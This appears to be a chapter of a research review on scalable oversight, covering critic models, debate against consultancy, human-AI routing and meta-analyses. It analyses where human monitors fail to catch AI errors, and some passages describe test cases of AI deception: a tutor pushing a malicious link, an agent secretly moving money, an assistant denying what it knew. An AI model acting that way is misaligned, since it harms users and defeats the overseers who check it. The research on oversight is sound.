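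People training a critic cannot reward it for finding a bug that they miss themselves, so McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to plant bugs. Each programmer inserted a subtle error into code written by ChatGPT, described the error, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The programmer then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing which error they should identify. The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF steps.

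The researchers tested the critic on new planted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made itself and a human reviewer had noticed during ordinary training work. They compared its critiques with those of contractors from the same pool, who had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters who did not know the source of a critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' in 63 percent of cases for natural bugs and more than 80 percent for planted ones. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, and secondly to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries.

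Both sets of bugs differ somewhat from those an overseer faces. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more serious than ChatGPT's usual mistakes, and people had already found all the natural ones. Neither set included natural bugs that everyone misses, which matter most for oversight.

CriticGPT also complained about trivial points and reported bugs that did not exist, and it did both more often than people. A longer critique finds more real problems and more imaginary ones. The researchers could adjust the balance by having the system write 28 versions of a critique and select the one with the highest value of

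reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised,

where a larger c favours longer critiques. They did not know which setting would be best for training an assistant.

In another condition, contractors started with a review form containing CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people working alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing some of the invented bugs, which can otherwise cancel the benefit of using a critic.

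All the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the results do not show how often a reviewer with a critic would find fault with correct code. Another test offers a little evidence on that question. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, they showed the critique to a second reviewer, who agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison favors the critic because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged. There was also no reference answer, so some second reviewers may have accepted critiques that were wrong.

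OpenAI has since put the idea to everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reports that an AI reviewer examines every change OpenAI's programmers propose to the company's own code, and that more than 80 percent of the programmers' reactions to it are positive. Unlike CriticGPT, which saw only short, isolated pieces of code, the new reviewer can read all the files in the project being changed. It does significantly better with this context than with the changed lines alone.

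A positive reaction shows that a programmer found a comment useful, which is some evidence that the comment was right, but it gives no information about the bugs the reviewer missed. The same Codex model writes and reviews code, so it may well overlook the same problems in both roles. Trębacz also names developers' over-reliance on the reviewer as a new risk. To measure it, OpenAI would need to plant bugs again and see whether programmers catch fewer of them once they are used to having a reviewer.

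### One adviser or two

Debate adds an opponent, who has a reason to point out whatever the first AI leaves out. Most trials compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers randomly assign the adviser to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly members of New York University's debating team, in order to have the strongest debaters available. The questions again came from hard reading tests on science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters had the full story. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked real quotations so that the judge could trust them. After every round the judge gave a probability for each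 answer and either ended the debate or asked for another round.

Judges were right in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. In about half of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate would have quoted. The most common cause of mistakes in debate was that the honest debater had overlooked good evidence. In a quarter of the debate mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim.

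The judges' scores are less flattering than their accuracy. After t extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer a probability of p scored

log₂ p − 0.05t.

A judge who stops at once with "50-50" scores −1, while one who finishes with 95 percent on the wrong answer scores below −4. The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. Judges in consultancies were right three times out of four, but on average they would have scored higher by stopping at once with "50-50".

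The design has weaknesses, since the team began the consultancies four months after the debates and its pool of debaters changed in the meantime. Debate also lost its advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, with judges right 78 percent of the time in debates and 80 percent in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent), probably because its clumsy arguments revealed that the answer was wrong.

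This suggests that debate should compare more favourably with consultancy as models become more persuasive. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea with AI advisers of different strengths, again hiding the text from the judge. They ran each debate in both orders so neither answer gained by coming first. A stronger consultant won the judge's agreement more often whether it was right or wrong, which lowered the judge's accuracy. Making debaters more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy. Human judges of the AI debates were right 88 percent of the time.

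Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weak AI models and added questions in mathematics, coding, logic and image understanding. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer directly, without an adviser, on tasks where the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see.

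### Judges who already have an opinion

A science-fiction story is an easy test case when the judge has no prior view about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead tested claims about COVID-19, with 34 judges who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were sceptics. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

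Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single consultant fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of their sessions with a consultant and 9 percent of their debate sessions. Among sceptics, final accuracy was less than five points higher with debate, which could be chance. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than 896 independent judgements would be.

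The newest trial also had the most participants. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge read one debate, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn.

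Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028) but did not really change after a consultancy (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. If all its members had ignored the debate and guessed at random for their second answer, their accuracy would have risen by about nine points. The final figure comes from roughly 90 people, so its margin of error is about ten points either way, and it is not clearly above 50 percent or the figure for consultancy.

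Combining judges gave better results. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Among judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate, 75 percent were right, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. An organisation could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

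AI judges had mixed results. When five commercial models started with no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after reading the debates, from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which was not quite statistically significant. The researchers also tested the models with an assigned belief about the topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the rest. GPT-4o then rose significantly from 53.8 to 60.9 percent, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, while the other three hardly changed.

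Three of the trials with human judges differed in how much the judge could verify. Michael and colleagues' judges saw certified quotations and gained by far the most. Rahman and colleagues' debaters cited sources. Carro and colleagues' judges had only the debaters' word, given in short statements. The trials differed in so many other ways that this comparison can only suggest that being able to verify claims helps judges, but Bowman and colleagues' participants also did best where they could look things up in the story.

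### What to compare debate with

If an AI consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, someone who always accepts its answer will be right 50 percent of the time. This deference baseline is unrealistically low, because developers do not release assistants that do this.

Rahman and colleagues' results show how much depends on this choice. Putting their sessions together, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 percent of the time when it was wrong. If the consultant were right on a share A of the claims and people treated it in the same way, their accuracy would be

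0.84A + 0.37(1 − A).

At A = 0.5 this is about 60 percent, ten points below debate. At A = 0.7 it equals debate's 70 percent. At A = 0.9 it is 79 percent, so the same judges with the same habits would do better with one adviser than with two. They would do better still, at 90 percent, if they accepted everything the one adviser told them.

Open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it believes, is a tougher comparison. Recchia and colleagues' participants were in roughly this position. When Kenton and colleagues tested it with their AI judges, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Judges did better with debate when the AI's own answer was wrong, and worse when it was right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

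The table compares most of the human trials. It omits CriticGPT because the CriticGPT tests included no correct code. A dash means there is no figure or the measure does not apply, as with debate, which offers no single answer to accept.

| Trial and kind of help | Accuracy before or without help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy from always accepting the AI | AI's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
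| Bowman: chat, exam questions | 57% | 75% | 57–66% | – |
| Bowman: chat, timed stories | 49% | 77% | 59–67% | – |
| Recchia: chat, both groups | 55% | 71% | 75% | 38% |
| Recchia: AI answer and web research | 73% (ten other people) | 74% | 75% | – |
| Recchia: the same with AI guidance | 73% (ten other people) | 73% | 75% | – |
| Michael: human consultant | about 50% | 74% | about 50% | 60% |
| Michael: human debate | about 50% | 84% | – | – |
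| Rahman: AI consultant | 61% | 60% | about 50% | 37% |
| Rahman: AI debate | 63% | 70% | – | – |
| Carro: AI consultant | 51% | 49% | about 50% | – |
| Carro: AI debate | 41% | 58% | – | – |

Most kinds of help made people more accurate, but only Bowman and colleagues' participants were clearly more accurate than a model that was trying to answer correctly. On the exam questions, their advantage may have come from knowledge that later models also have. In Carro and colleagues' trial, the deference baseline would have been very hard to beat. The researchers had chosen five commercial models as the weaker party, yet before reading any debate, and with no assigned belief, these models answered the same kind of question correctly 85 to 93 percent of the time. A person who believed one of these models' answers would have done far better than the people who judged a debate between two copies of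 a stronger model.

That comparison assumes that the model is trying to tell the truth, but an overseer may need to find out whether it is. For somebody who fears that a system will argue skilfully for a falsehood, a consultant who deliberately does so is a fair test, and average accuracy on ordinary questions is little comfort. The last column shows that when their only adviser argued for the wrong answer, people rejected that answer 60 percent of the time if the adviser was a skilled human, and 37 percent of the time if it was GPT-4o discussing a subject they already had opinions about.

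## Experiments with AI evidence, divided tasks and routing

In those trials, people judged every question, whereas routing can send them only the cases where the AI tends to fail. Three studies tested routing and several kinds of help for the people who get these difficult cases. Rishub Jain helped lead all three, so the later studies could build on the first but are not independent of it.

### A fact-checker that votes with itself

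*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,918 sentences that Google's assistant Gemini had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical example is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict served as the reference answer.

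The Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini to do the same job. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for each one, picks short quotations from the results, reasons from them, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. A simple program confirms that the quotations are genuine.

The model checked every sentence 50 times. After the researchers discarded badly formatted reports, about 33 per sentence remained. They took the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of reports that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 reports had the verdict "accurate", for example, the answer was "accurate" and the confidence was 0.61. The AI was right more often when its confidence was higher, so disagreement among its reports was a sign that a sentence was difficult.

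Then 475 people recruited online, with no special skill in fact-checking, checked the same sentences by searching the web themselves. Individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time, the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time, and the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time.

The routing rule accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above 0.62 and otherwise takes the people's majority vote. It sent 280 sentences to people. The figures for the other 1,638 sentences follow from those that Jain and colleagues report:

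| | 1,638 sentences above 0.62 | 280 sentences at or below 0.62 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People, by majority vote | 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Routing | 92% (the AI's verdicts) | 71.3% (the people's) | 89.3% |

On the 280 difficult sentences, the people got about 30 more right than the AI did:

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30, and 30 / 1,918 ≈ 1.6%.

This accounts for the whole rise from 87.7 to 89.3 percent. The gain is statistically significant and a clear case of complementarity with an AI that outperforms people overall. It is small because the AI was unsure about only 280 sentences, or 15 percent. Even if people had judged all of these correctly, overall accuracy would have reached about 93.5 percent.

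The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds for these same sentences, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should. However, routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74. The paper's appendix gives the accuracy of the people's majority vote as 84.7 percent instead of 80.6, without explaining the difference, but the AI was more accurate in either case.

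### Evidence without the verdict

Seeing the AI's work might help people judge the 280 difficult sentences, but it might also make them do worse, because the AI was less accurate than they were on these sentences. Before the results were in, Bridgers (2024) warned in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that a rise in average accuracy can hide harm on the cases where the AI is wrong. The team therefore measured those cases separately.

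Jain and colleagues divided a pool of people into ten groups, and an average of 72 took part in each. One group worked without help. The others saw different parts of the AI's report, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. The figure marked with an asterisk does not appear in the paper and is approximated from the other two in its row.

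| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45%* |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

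The search results with quotations were the only form of help that made people significantly more accurate overall. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The full report helped more when the AI was right, but it cut the share of AI errors that people caught from about 62 to 45 percent, which cancelled most of the benefit. Showing only the AI's verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone seemed to lower accuracy on the AI's errors too, but that result just missed statistical significance.

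A likely explanation is that a search can turn up useful pages even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. Selecting quotations also seems to matter, since people took the longest to work through unsorted search results, which did not make them more accurate.

The harm from the full report is better established than the benefit from evidence alone. The harm had a p-value below 0.001, while the overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023 and was the best of nine comparisons. If none of the nine kinds of help worked, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about a fifth of the time. Overall accuracy was also not significantly higher with evidence alone than with the full report.

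In a further test, the researchers doubled people's hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent of their answers right. People who saw the full report still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people without help. In the same test, evidence alone raised accuracy from 68.9 to 72.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two opposing reports resemble a one-round debate, and they did not help. This is weak evidence against debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and people had to read twice as much text as in any other condition and may have ignored it.

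### What practice did

To get enough votes on each sentence, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people. Individually, they were right on 75.1 percent of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5 percent. Routing with these votes scored 91.3 percent overall, two percentage points more than routing with the original, unaided votes.

But the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the aided people had already practised the task. Practice may explain much of their advantage, because in a later round people without any help were right on 74.1 percent of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3 percent, and almost as often as the people who had seen the evidence. Over all 1,918 sentences, the accuracy of unaided individuals rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent.

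In that later round, routing scored 90.3 percent with unaided people and 90.5 percent with people who saw the evidence, so the evidence now made almost no difference. The full report with a confidence score now lowered even the average individual accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 74.1 to 70.0 percent, because practised people lost more accuracy when they gave up their own judgement.

Practice may not explain the whole improvement, since people who were bad at the task may have stopped coming back. Either way, the evidence cannot account for all of the 91.3 percent. Routing has firmer support because it beat the AI alone with both the early votes and the later ones, although both comparisons used the same sentences and AI verdicts. If an organisation employs the same overseers for months, their need for help will probably change, so a single trial with beginners would be a poor guide.

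A commenter on *Human-AI Complementarity*, a forum post about this line of research, objects that improving human accuracy cannot be the main plan, because people are inconsistent even in neutral settings. The fact-checking results partly weaken this objection, because voting reduced the effect of inconsistency and experienced people did much better than beginners. But these gains came on a task with reference answers and may not extend to matters of taste.

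### The same idea on other kinds of task

Checking facts suits routing unusually well because people can look things up. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled a more varied set of 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required searching for facts or reading long stories, some were logic puzzles or advanced science questions, and some showed a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. They collected unaided answers from 420 people and 20 answers per question from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

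They left one source out of the routing tests because the model had answered 98 percent of its questions correctly. They chose the thresholds on 40 percent of the remaining questions and tested on the other 60 percent, which avoided the first study's problem with thresholds. On the 952 test questions, the people's majority vote was right 49.9 percent of the time, the AI 68.9 percent, and the best routing method 69.3 percent. The best routing method therefore got four more questions right than the AI, and the study was far too small to tell such a gain from chance.

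On 85 of the questions, about 9 percent, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect router would have scored 77.8 percent. The actual router sent only nine of those 85 to people. Its net gain was four correct answers, so it must have lost about five of the AI's correct answers by sending other questions to people.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. It averaged 0.65 on questions that only the people got right and 0.52 on those nobody got right. Sending people the questions with low AI confidence therefore tends to give them questions that are hard for everyone. Even with the best confidence threshold, chosen after seeing the test answers, routing would have scored only 69.5 percent.

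On the deception questions, the model's confidence was about as good as guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. It scored about 0.5 on the ranking score used earlier to judge forecasts, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet these questions had the largest potential gain. In one of the three deception sources, people corrected the AI on 22 percent of the items, and routing captured none of that gain.

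### Two suggestions and a vote

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent.

The AI was right on 46 of these questions and wrong on 76. Where it was right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points, and where it was wrong, by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Weighting each rise by its share of the questions gives

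(46/122) × 17.4 + (76/122) × 5.3 ≈ 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points.

Two-thirds of the gain therefore came from questions that the AI could already answer. The researchers call this pattern over-reliance, but it does not meet Jain and colleagues' definition, because people did no worse on questions the AI got wrong than they had without help. When the AI's answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61 percent of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

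Voting improved accuracy much less when people had seen the two suggestions. On the 122 questions, it raised accuracy from 28.4 to 35.2 percent without the suggestions, but only from 38.3 to 38.5 percent with them. The most plausible reason is that people who had read the same suggestions made the same mistakes, which left little for a vote to correct. An evaluator who tested the suggestions only on single raters could easily overestimate how much they would improve a panel's accuracy.

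### Dividing a question into parts

In the second kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered each with a stated confidence. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could change its other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

The table shows the number of correct answers on the same 122 questions. The columns for people show the majority vote of three, and the column for divided tasks shows the majority of three combined answers.

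| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | People shown two answers | Divided between people and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts by search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very specialised questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
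| **All** | **122** | **43** | **47** | **36** | **46** |

Dividing the task worked best for questions that already required a series of separate look-ups. For example, identifying a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events requires finding the year and then searching for the politician. The AI identified the steps it was unsure of and passed about half the subtasks in this category to people, who could search for them one at a time. Together they answered more questions correctly than either people or the AI alone, but only by two questions in one comparison and five in the other.

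On the long stories, the method also did much better than unaided people, but people contributed almost nothing to that result. The AI handled 99.5 percent of the subtasks, and the final score was the same as the AI's score alone.

The science questions needed several pieces of expert reasoning at once, and the people were not experts. On some questions the AI answered every subtask confidently and wrongly, so the method never triggered a request for help. The drop from six to one may still overstate the damage, because the correct option was mistakenly always listed first in this set, and people chose the first option almost twice as often as in other multiple-choice sets. This may have raised their unaided score.

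The method failed completely on deception. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and cats. In another case, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of them involved checking whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. The AI alone had judged 14 of the 17 cases correctly, so dividing the task had removed the question that mattered. Someone reviewing the subtasks one by one could have approved all of them without noticing the deception.

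Xu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to write subtasks about the AI's conduct instead of the conversation's topic. This might fix the failure they found, but an overseer would still depend on the model to decide what needs checking.

### Nearly four thousand safety questions

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, with 416 people and 3,957 items from eight sources. Most items resembled an overseer's work, such as judging whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user would prefer. Three people answered each item in each of three conditions: without help, with up to three suggested answers, and with a divided task.

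This time, people and the AI were almost equally accurate, whereas people had been much less accurate than GPT-5-mini. The majority answer of unaided people was right on 62.5 percent of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 percent. Because they made different mistakes, perfect routing would have been right on 78.0 percent. Routing therefore had more room to improve accuracy than in either earlier study.

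The researchers had tried to prevent over-reliance by putting the suggested answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. For divided tasks, they had the model explain how each subtask served the overall aim, so that it would not stray from the question again. The suggestions came from Sonnet and the divided tasks from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it.

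| | Unaided | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Unaided | Divided tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People's accuracy on the AI's errors | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help caught far fewer of the AI's errors. As in the invented example of the historian, this lowered the highest accuracy that routing could reach. Without help, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all items. With suggestions, that share was about 7 percent, so even a perfect router could have scored no more than about 72.5 percent.

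In many cases, one of Sonnet's suggestions was correct. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on one test of deception and 16 percent on a test of which reply users prefer. In one conversation, an assistant told a user that "B: statistically less likely" described their demographic group's risk of an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided people recognised the denial as deceptive. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called it honest, although one suggestion explained the contradiction.

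People's role in the divided tasks was mostly to approve work the AI had already done. On a test of cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left people nothing to fill in.

### Why these are comparisons and not causes

Shi and colleagues state that the differences between conditions do not measure the causal effect of the help. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements on the 640 robot plans. On a test about fair treatment of different groups, both kinds of help seemed to raise accuracy by more than 30 points, but the unaided figure came from only 13 people.

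The comparison also covers only Sonnet's and Gemini's independent answers to the same items, which may have differed from the advice on the screen. A low error-catching rate here means that people were wrong on the items the model got wrong when working alone, but it does not show that they copied bad advice.

Software that reads answers can create a false effect. On the cultural test, it initially discarded 26 percent of unaided ratings but almost none from divided tasks, because people without help had typed their answers in many different formats. This error accounted for most of the apparent advantage of divided tasks on that test until the researchers corrected it. Some reference answers are also debatable. On the test of preferred replies, people did not see all of the earlier conversation the original user had seen.

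For these reasons, the exact size of the fall in error-catching is uncertain. It is still plausible that the help caused the fall, because it appeared with two kinds of help and two models, and Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared groups from one pool in the same period.

### What routing gained

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing scored on average 0.3 points lower than people or AI, whichever did better on that test.

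That is a demanding comparison, because an organisation would have to know in advance whether people or the AI were better at each task. A simple rule was to use the people's answer when the three people agreed with one another more than Sonnet's five answers did, and Sonnet's answer otherwise. Compared with using Sonnet for everything, this rule raised accuracy over all the test items from 67.0 to 67.9 percent. The gain was statistically significant but small compared with the 12 points that perfect routing would have added.

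The router missed many of the cases an overseer would care about most. In 39 cases on unsafe household tasks, all five of Sonnet's answers agreed on a wrong verdict that people would have corrected. The rule gave ties to the AI, so even unanimous human judgement could not overrule Sonnet's unanimous answers. Methods that read the internal activity of a smaller open model, or trained it further to predict its own mistakes, improved results on some tests and worsened them on others.

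The researchers also tested whether the content of a question could guide routing. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people seemed better at tasks such as simple factual look-ups and noticing social manipulation, while the AI seemed better at tasks such as multi-step reasoning and identifying technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned these observations into instructions for a language model, which read each question and chose who should answer it. On average, this routing did about as well as the AI alone or people alone, and far worse than a perfect router. The patterns in the earlier data had looked convincing, but they came from small numbers of questions and did not hold for the new ones.

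### Why the first result did not carry over

The studies' results may differ partly because the AI's confidence was more useful in some than in others. Confidence helps with routing only if it is lower on the AI's errors, specifically those that people can correct. Jain and colleagues' measure had this property for fact-checking. Even a perfectly calibrated model can lack it. If a model is right on 70 percent of questions and states 70 percent confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but a router cannot use its confidence to tell the questions apart. In the later studies, rescaling the confidence scores made them better calibrated on average but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

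The type of task probably matters even more. The original gain did reappear on questions that people could answer by searching. In Xu and colleagues' study, routing raised accuracy on these questions from 86.7 to 88.3 percent, a gain of three questions out of 180. In Shi and colleagues' study, it raised Sonnet's accuracy on such questions from 81 to about 86 percent but added only 0.4 points for Gemini, which was more accurate. An AI that searches badly will often get conflicting results and have low confidence, while a person can still look for a better page. When an AI misreads a conversation, it may misread it the same way every time.

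The studies also differed in access to search. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker gave people pages it had found on the web. Shi and colleagues' helpers had no search tool, although the models that study compared people with had one for the factual tests. On the fact-finding questions, the suggested answers were associated with a 26-point fall in people's accuracy. This result is better evidence about advice from an AI's memory than about help from an AI that can search.

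Finally, the later studies did not repeat the form of help that had worked, evidence without a verdict. Suggested answers and filled-in subtasks both give people the AI's conclusions, much like the verdicts and reasoning that had caused over-reliance in the first study. Nobody has tried evidence without a verdict on safety questions, so the later results do not show that it fails on them.

None of the studies changed these factors one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributed. Shi and colleagues propose testing evidence-only help on questions that the AI answers confidently but wrongly. Members of the original team left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit whose first goal is better judges. Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. That may not be enough, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did so and still became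 more confident in wrong answers after reading GPT-4's.

It is also unclear what evidence without a verdict would look like for a task such as detecting deception. A fact-checker can quote an outside source, but the evidence for deception is usually in the conversation itself. Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted. People would still see the question, but they would know from a highlight that the AI suspects something. They might also pay less attention to a passage the AI failed to highlight than they would have without any help.

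## Meta-analysis and trials in professional work

The oversight experiments described so far are few, and the same people ran several of them. Far more studies have tested people working with AI on tasks such as reading medical images, spotting fake reviews and predicting house prices. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool the results of many such studies.

### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scoring systems, the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

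g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for small samples.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 67 percent of the time. But the combination did worse on average than whichever party did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This second comparison is slightly biased against the combination because, in a small experiment, the party with the higher score may just have been lucky, which raises the baseline.

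The average also combines opposite effects. The combination beat both people and the AI when people did better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI did better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used an AI that was 73 percent accurate on both. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, so a possible reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If that is right, then as models improve, there will be more tasks where people working with the AI do worse than the AI alone.

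The results also varied by type of task. The g against the better party was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 of the 370 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. The negative figure is the relevant one for oversight, because an overseer who approves or rejects a eulogy is making a decision, even though writing the eulogy is a creative task.

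Most of these experiments used older AI systems built for one task. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 420 almost entirely different papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second figure, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, that figure shrinks to −0.20, so there is no good evidence that generative AI is a worse partner than the older systems were.

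AI agents found the papers for this update, read them and extracted the numbers. A model from another company rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no mistakes. Even if it would have caught every mistake, by the rule of three, the extracted figures could still be wrong for up to 10 percent of the papers.

Surprisingly, showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that people could not learn how to interpret the explanations. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the analysis included conditions in which participants found out the right answers. Against the better party, g was 0.30 when people had both explanations and this feedback, and −0.31 when they had explanations alone. No experiment had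 varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. But the idea is consistent with Bowman and colleagues' trial, where people who saw the right answer after every question did better than the model.

### One radiologist or two

The strongest trial in professional work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

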